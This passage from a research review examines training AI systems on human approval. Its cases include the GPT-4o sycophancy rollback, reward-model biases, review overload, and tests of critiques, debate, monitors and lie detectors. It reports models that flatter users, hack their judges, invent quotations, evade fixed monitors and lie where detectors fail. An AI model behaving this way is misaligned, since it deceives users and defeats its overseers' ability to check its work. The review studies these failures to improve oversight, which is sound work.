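These experiments show that current systems can persuade people, but not that training on approval made them persuasive. The researchers told the models to persuade, using strategies that had worked in earlier studies, and trained none of them on the participants' reactions. Commercial models have already had some training on human feedback, but the experiments can't separate its effect from that of general ability. Unlike Wen and colleagues' judges, the participants weren't paid to find mistakes. Their opinions of a policy proposal also couldn't be checked against a correct answer, so a change of attitude isn't necessarily an error.

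The ratings participants gave their partners are closer to training labels. When the researchers limited the speed and length of the AI systems' responses, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned both fell by about 12 points. A system trained on ratings like these would probably earn more reward by making more claims, and little of that reward would depend on whether the claims were true. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in wrong answers from a system that hadn't been trained to persuade them. Judges would probably accept mistakes more readily from a system trained on such ratings.

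## What deployed systems show

In April 2025, OpenAI added its users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was too eager to please. Records from deployed products cover real users doing real work, which simulated users and hired judges can only imitate. But companies usually change several things at once and choose what to publish, so causes are harder to establish than in an experiment.

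### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

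OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of its users and added fresher training data.

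Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

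The user test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured users' approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers could notice problems that the user test missed because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

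OpenAI is in a position to know what it changed, what its tests showed and why it released the model. It was less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

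OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the ratings to confirm their role. It published no such comparison, and no figures for how often either version was sycophantic. Williams and colleagues had already produced similar behaviour by training on simulated user feedback. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but doesn't show how much the ratings contributed here.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is still a form of approval, but a user who acted on bad advice has had time to find out that it was bad. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when user tests look good.

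### What reward models favour

Before the GPT-4o update, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had found that reward models often scored an answer that agreed with the user above a correct one. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues cite this finding and test whether it still holds for five openly available reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking.

They first kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added the user's suggested answer to the question, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and checked whether the model now scored that answer highest.

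| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Sides with the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |

Without a suggestion, no model would have picked the wrong answer on any of these questions. DeBERTa's results are partly erratic, because it abandoned a correct answer 40% of the time even when the user agreed with that answer. The other four clearly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones but still followed many of the bad ones. Skywork-Llama, which led the public ranking, followed them on almost a third of the questions.

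Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with agreement and subtracting it. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This is probably because users are often right, so agreeing with them is a useful sign of a good answer.

All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher. A policy trained on these scores would get higher scores for sounding certain, even when doubt was warranted.

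Attempts to correct length bias can overshoot. Fein and colleagues gave the models mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct one of either 170 or 480 words. DeBERTa favoured the correct answer when it was long but did no better than chance when the correct answer was short. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other superficial features that can affect scores, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

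These tests measure reward models, not the judges who labeled their training data or the chatbots trained on those models' scores. They show that widely available reward models contain errors a chatbot could learn to exploit, but not how far any deployed chatbot has done so. They also don't show whether a bias came from the labels or from poor extrapolation, and they rely mostly on questions with known answers.

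### Winning votes on Chatbot Arena

Developers also have a commercial reason to seek users' approval. Chatbot Arena turns its users' choices between chatbot answers into a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and withdraw scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

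Choosing the highest of 27 scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If each score had a random error with a hypothetical standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove that advantage. But if the versions differ in how well they please voters, the winner will still lead in fresh votes, even if voters prefer it because it sounds confident or friendly.

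In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, in the public ranking. It released a different version for download, which ranked far lower when voters compared it with other models. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They also disputed the criticisms in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people like best.

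That defence is reasonable when the goal is to measure what voters prefer, but weaker for questions of fact. The ranking can also become less informative as companies compete on it, even if the operators do nothing improper.

Access to voting data may matter as much as private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. In its experiments, training on more of this data improved results on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, by up to 112%, enough to raise a score of 20 to about 42. The paper attributes such gains to fitting the Arena's particular questions and voters rather than to general improvement in the models. A higher rank is therefore weak evidence that the tuned models became more accurate, though the finding doesn't show that they became less accurate.

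### What happens when there is too much to check

In all these cases, people could at least read the answers they were judging. As AI systems produce more work, reviewers may have to check only a sample of it, approve it after a quick look, or leave the checking to another machine.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that reviewers can carefully check 100 outputs a week and would catch 80% of the faulty ones they check. An AI system produces 300 outputs a week, 30 of them faulty. If the reviewers check a random 100, they will catch about 8 faulty outputs and 22 will get through. If they rush through all 300 and catch only 30% of the faulty ones, they will catch 9 and miss 21.

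Carefully checking a sample and rushing through everything give users almost the same results, but they differ for training. The careful checks produce 92 approvals, of which 2 are wrong. The rushed checks produce 291, of which 21 are wrong, and nothing in the record distinguishes rushed approvals from careful ones. If the sample is random, reviewers can also use it to estimate how many faults they missed in the unchecked outputs.

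Reviewers may do better by checking the outputs that look risky. But work that only looks safe then escapes review, and training on approval could make such work more common. An automated reviewer can check every output, but the outcome then depends on that reviewer's errors.

### Code review at one company

Software development offers the best measurements of this pressure because programmers usually submit each change as a "pull request", which colleagues can examine before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

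Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI tools, using 113 who never did to estimate the general trend. They estimated that the tools had multiplied monthly pull requests by about 1.46 by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

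Whatever the cause, reviewers had far more to read. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

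The percentages don't show that the total also changed. The table applies them to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming the earlier shares held then.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Changes that no person reviewed became about nine times as common.

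This is clear evidence that automated review replaced part of human review. The evidence for hasty approval is weaker, since a reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read the change carefully. Both trends also had causes besides overload. Late in the period, the company adopted a policy of sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues had no comparison group for the trends in review, so they only describe those trends.

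The obvious measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower or less visible damage. A merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval becomes easier, and people reverse a change only after noticing a problem. Many of the reviews the company dropped may also have been finding no problems.

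Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to receive human review, and they took about 20% longer to merge after a person first looked at them. The decline in human review was therefore a change in how the company handled code in general, and reviewers weren't simply approving AI-written code without scrutiny.

### Other projects

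*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of their pull requests without signs of AI use received a formal human review, and the median rate for those with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the pull requests, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI code. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors whose work shows heavy automation, the review rate was already only about 50% at the start of 2024, before AI agents could have caused the low rate. It later fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

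Some evidence suggests that projects choose what to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the rate varied only between 8% and 14%. Reviewers seem to save their time for code whose failure would matter more. This is sensible, although a weak test can let later faults through.

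The same study found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whereas *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. The two studies used different samples and counted differently. The first calculates a rate for each project before comparing projects, so that a few very large ones don't dominate the result.

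Less review doesn't always mean less attention. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), AI agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that AI-written pull requests merge less often than human ones, which suggests that reviewers still reject some of them. None of these studies randomly assigned code to more or less review, so they can't show how many faults more review would have caught.

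### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Specialists can take months to check a single major proof.

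About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. It had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group hadn't endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

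OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims. As of late November, no further withdrawals had been reported.

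Three in 722 is 0.4%, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody has reported checking all the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician was overwhelmed just reading the list of summaries, which is about 40 pages long. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

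Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to follow the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A reviewer in that position can't confirm the proof or find a mistake in it.

Lean is a much better replacement for a human check than an AI reviewer's opinion, because fluent writing doesn't help a faulty proof pass. But it verifies only the statement in the code, so someone still has to confirm that it matches the one in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thought the code probably contained a valid solution,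 according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

A proof checker also can't verify that a result is new or that a paper credits earlier work. Experts who spent days on an earlier OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

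Nothing OpenAI has published indicates that it trained the model on mathematicians' approval of its proofs, so the release shows how a large volume of proofs affects judges but not what training on their verdicts would do. The release also leaves out the model's failures, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model didn't solve. If OpenAI also published the failed attempts, mathematicians could study how often the model writes convincing but wrong proofs.

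## Tests of methods that help the judge

Software such as Lean can check a formal proof, but most of the work that people judge can't be checked automatically. Researchers have therefore tried to restore the conditions under which human judgments are accurate. Critiques make up for a judge's limited skill and time, as does dividing the judging between people and AI. Debate rewards an opponent for exposing misleading outputs. Two other methods give the judge more to observe, either a full record of what the system did or measurements from inside a network. None of these five methods is mainly meant to fix unrepresentative labels, which developers still handle by collecting new ones.

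### Critiques

A critique is a model's written account of the flaws in an output, which a judge reads before giving a verdict. Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out should take less skill and time than finding it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues later found the same for computer code, using a model called CriticGPT. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites both results and warns that such critics sometimes invent problems. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people did better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone.

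The main objection is that the judge has to evaluate the critique too. A critic can correctly say that a solution is wrong but give a bad reason, and a judge who can't tell that the reason is bad will accept it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this might happen. The team, which also ran the confirmation-bias experiments, collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or described its errors. The team then tested whether eight models could tell flawed solutions from correct ones and identify the errors.

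The table shows how often the best model and human experts named the right error, for the sets where the researchers tested people.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions chosen to be difficult for models | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
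| US contract and evidence law | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The 34% comes from a single clinician, so it is weak evidence of what a group of doctors could do. Arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason were the hardest for both models and people. Experts also often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so part of the difficulty may come from the answer key.

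Recognizing that a solution is flawed turned out to be a different skill from identifying the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. If developers train a critic by rewarding correct verdicts, it will get the same reward for rejecting a wrong solution whether the error it names is real or invented.

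Recchia and colleagues tested critics, not whether critiques help a judge, and newer models would probably score higher. A more direct test used default judgments, which are court rulings for one side because the other never responded. Someone has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In a study with 204 people, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at this. They rejected more invalid claims without rejecting many more valid ones, and they also outperformed the assistant working alone. The paper suggests that such help works best where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. That is probably true of checking a claim against a list of legal requirements, but it was not true for the mathematician who found a solution to his favourite problem unintelligible.

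### Dividing the judging between people and AI

An AI judge that is more accurate than people on average may still be less accurate on some cases. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two ways to use this. In "hybridization", people and an AI system judge separately, and each case goes to whichever is more likely to be right. In "rater assistance", the AI system helps people with the cases they receive.

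Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Freelancers and an AI judge with a search engine each decided whether a sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with gold labels. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed. People took over the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

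| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI judge alone | 87.7% |
| AI judge, with people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI judge had found | 91.3% |

The combination worked because the AI judge was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, while people were right on 71.3%.

The kind of help also mattered. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions, from bare search results to the AI judge's full reasoning, verdict and confidence. People who saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI judge was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Only the version with search results and quotations but no conclusion helped people when the AI judge was right without making them do worse when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers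 got the less useful kind of help, because they saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research.

Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. The people who saw the evidence could have taken part in the earlier rounds, while the unassisted people they were compared with were newer to the task. In a later round, practised people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to them, and seeing the AI judge's full output made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which may slightly overstate the combination's accuracy.

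A broader test found almost no benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on general knowledge, science, long documents and deception, with more than 420 participants. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best combination of the two was right 69.3% of the time, or about four more questions than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

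Perfect routing would have raised accuracy further, to about 78%, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right, although people were slightly more accurate than the model on one set of them. Jain and colleagues' AI judge had much better-calibrated confidence, which is probably the main reason the results differed.

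Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. A second method split each question into smaller parts and gave people the parts the model was unsure about. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about the system's behavior.

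Neither study trained a system on the combined verdicts, and doing so could undermine the routing. A policy would gain from outputs that make the AI judge confidently wrong, because those outputs would never reach a person. Wang's small policies learned to produce such outputs. Having people check a random sample of the cases where the AI judge is confident would reveal the problem, but would take some of the time routing saves.

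Bridgers and colleagues argue that people will always be needed as the source of information about human values. A reader of the original proposal objected that people's answers change with the framing, and that a capable enough AI system could predict what a committee of people would say, so the committee need not meet. The researchers answered that somebody would still have to check the predictions, which seems right. A further problem is that, on questions of fact, a system that predicts the committee perfectly is an evaluation simulator, so it would reproduce the committee's mistakes.

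### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing conclusions before a judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. A judge who couldn't find an error alone may recognise it when an opponent points it out. If opponents usually point out errors, false claims stop earning reward.

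The best-known objection is that a debater can make an obfuscated argument, a false case too complex to refute. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 200 steps, one of which is flawed, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but has only a 1 in 200 chance of challenging the flawed step. Each step looks 99.5% likely to be sound, so the judge sees nothing wrong with whichever step is challenged. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because many true conclusions also need 200 steps. Obfuscated arguments would weaken plans such as Buhl and colleagues' safety case, in which debates decide whether each action was acceptable.

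In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a revised procedure in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. The proof requires a kind of stability, roughly that tiny changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion. It is unknown how many real arguments meet this condition.

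Tests with people have had mixed results. In two experiments from 2022, short debates didn't significantly help people answer questions about long passages. Later work found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. The clearest benefits came when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games and found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but that every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

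Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, tested what happens during training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judges.) It used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The model being trained was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The model in training was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon overtook it.

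In the debate version, the policy wrote solutions as the solver and short objections to them as the critic. The judge read a solution and its objection and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This training did not use the answer key.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
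|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept about the same accuracy for much longer, the solver did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy held.

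Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only half of each batch trained the solver, but the researchers compared the two methods at the same number of steps. Based on Gao and colleagues' curves, it may be fairer to compare policies that have moved equally far from their starting point. Slower training alone doesn't obviously explain debate's higher peak, but the peaks are only two points apart and come from three runs without a critic and four with one.

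The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its objections grew long and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think current debate training leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic deceived the judge more and more.

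In separate runs, the researchers trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could learn to recognise wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has a similar problem, although solutions to competition problems are much shorter than the arguments that worry theorists.

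Simpler changes did worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, as RLHF usually does, led to faster reward hacking than asking it to judge one at a time. Using critics that were not trained alongside the solver worked no better than using none.

### A monitor that reads the whole record

A debate critic may be no better informed than the judge about what an AI agent actually did. Li and colleagues, whose bound on the judge's error appeared earlier, published a method in November 2026 for tasks where the judge sees only the result. They call it a partially observable game. An agent does a task and earns a reward based on what the judge sees. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record of the agent's actions and either accuses it of a particular deception or reports none. A third model, the verifier, checks the accusation, and a confirmed accusation costs the agent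 reward:

agent's payoff = reward from the judge − λ × verifier's score

monitor's payoff = verifier's score

An ideal verifier gives the monitor c points for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. The monitor then does best by telling the truth. If λ is large enough that the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the judge's limited view, the agent does best by not deceiving.

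A real verifier makes mistakes, but the incentive to report truthfully remains if the verifier's average error on any case is less than c/2. Without errors, a truthful report is worth at least c more than an untruthful one. An average error of up to ε can lower the truthful report's score by ε and raise the other's by ε, which leaves a difference of at least c − 2ε, and this is positive when ε is below c/2. The penalty must also remain large enough to outweigh the gains from deception.

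To keep errors small, the researchers require the monitor to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. A simple text search rejects any quotation that isn't in the record, and the verifier judges only whether the evidence supports the accusation. Without the text search, the verifier approved half of the false accusations, and the agent kept using forbidden information almost all the time.

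Li and colleagues trained agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters in three settings. In role-playing conversations, a user asked the agent about a mistake it had made or a hidden goal it was pursuing. In a question-answering task, the agent could look up the correct answers, although the rules forbade it. In an online shop, it had two restricted tools. The researchers started from agents that ordinary training for task success had taught to break the rules on nearly every question. They compared their method with others, including fixed monitors and mixed-in safety training. The table gives the best alternative first, and the original model, before any task training, counts as an alternative.

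| Agent | Deceptive replies in role play | Questions answered within the rules | Purchases completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.4% → 6.3% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 22.4% → 9.4% | 27.6% → 46.8% | 15.6% → 79.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.1% → 7.2% | 37.6% → 47.4% | 80.5% → 85.9% |

The paper's headline gains of 26.0%, 15.3% and 39.8% are percentage-point averages over the three agents. For the largest agent, the gains were only 10.9, 9.8 and 5.4 points. Three agents of only two sizes can't establish a trend, but the larger agents are the ones that matter for oversight.

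Training the monitor was important because, against one fixed monitor, deception in role play fell at first and then rose sharply as the agent found wordings the monitor missed. Agents learned to blame an audit on unrelated causes, or to admit to a mistake when the act was deliberate.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, counted the deceptive replies in role play, and agreed with people on 93.3% of a sample of 480. The other two settings needed no such judgment, because the software records whether an agent used a forbidden tool. Those results are therefore more reliable, but the deceptions were also easy to find for anyone with the record. The method doesn't help if the record leaves out what matters, or if the monitor can't understand the record even after reading every line, which was Christiano's objection to showing the judge more. The gains persisted when a 3-billion-parameter monitor checked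 the 8-billion-parameter agent, but the verifier in that test also had 8 billion parameters, so the whole arrangement was not weaker than the agent.

### Lie detectors in training

Developers could use a lie detector based on a network's internal activity to correct the labels, but the policy might then learn to lie in ways the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when the policy becomes honest and when it learns to evade the detector.

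The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and one that contradicts information given earlier. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the conversations, using correct labels, and applied it to the rest. Simulated judges then compared the two replies, valuing an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time (the paper gives 5%, which doesn't follow from these values). The models being trained were Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

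With reinforcement learning, the policies' honesty depended mainly on the share of lies the detector caught. Policies were mostly honest when it caught more than about 90%, but when it caught fewer than about 70%, they lied in over 85% of their replies, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies.

That threshold is surprisingly high. If a policy couldn't predict which lies would escape, and the detector caught a share p, the average value of lying would be

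2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is higher than 1, the value of the truth, only when p is below one third. Policies that lied when the detector caught more than half of all lies had therefore learned which kinds it missed. These are learnable mistakes in Friedl and colleagues' sense. A very sensitive detector probably worked because it left too few undetected lies in the data for the reward model to learn what they had in common. Cundy and Gleave warn that more capable models may learn this from fewer examples.

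A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model also kept policies honest, even with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and at the extreme all replies followed one stilted template. The strong penalty helped because the starting model was already fairly honest, and it would keep a deceptive starting model deceptive just as well.

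Direct preference optimization led to deception rates under 25% at realistic detector settings. It learns from a fixed set of replies and doesn't try out new ones, so there is little opportunity for training to turn up deception that the detector misses. Developers often prefer methods that try new replies because they tend to give better results, so reducing deception this way may make the results worse.

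Friedl and colleagues' second impossibility theorem rests on the assumption that training depends only on the agent's behaviour, and the method only partly escapes it. The detector goes beyond behaviour by reading the original model's internal activity as that model processes a reply, but only to produce labels. The reward model then scores the text alone, so during training the policy's reward depends only on what it writes. This had the advantage that the policy could evade the detector only by changing its words, not its internal activity. Reading the policy's own activity during training would give more direct evidence of what it represents as true, but would also reward the policy for changing that activity to evade the detector.

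The detector's labels came from cases where the truth was written in the conversation. Developers would most need the detector where people don't know the answer, but it may not work there, just as the probe that worked on planted flaws failed on Wen and colleagues' own model.

### How demanding the tests were

The five methods faced very different tests, so their results can't be ranked against one another.

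| Method | Did people act as judges? | Strength of the model relative to the judge | Was the judge's aid under training pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Yes for court judgments; in *FindTheFlaws*, people only provided a comparison | Best models often matched or beat individual experts at naming errors | No |
| Human and AI judges combined | Yes | AI judge more accurate than people by 7 points in one study and 19 in the other | No |
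| Debate training | No | Solver started slightly below the judge and soon overtook it | Yes, the critic trained to win |
| Partially observable game | No, except to check an automated grader | Agent no larger than the verifier in the main tests | Yes, the monitor trained while the verifier stayed fixed |
| Lie detectors | No, the judges were simulated | Judges followed a fixed rule and preferred any lie the detector missed | Yes, policies trained on labels that a fixed detector had influenced |

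None of these studies included both human judges and training. This is a serious gap because optimization pressure changed the results wherever researchers applied it. Fixed aids became much less useful once a policy could search for their weaknesses, unless they missed very little. Aids trained alongside the policy stayed useful longer, but they too could earn reward by misleading their judge, so the debate critic needed a word limit and the monitor had to quote its evidence.

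The quotation check worked well because it used a text search, which persuasive arguments can't influence. Jain and colleagues' most useful form of help also consisted of quotations from web pages, without the AI judge's conclusions. Such quotations, like the few correct answers that stabilised Rentschler and Roberts' training, give the judge information that can be used without trusting a model's opinion. A false claim can still come with a genuine but misleading quotation, as some of the arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task did. None of these experiments measured whether people would catch such quotations after a policy had trained against human judges.
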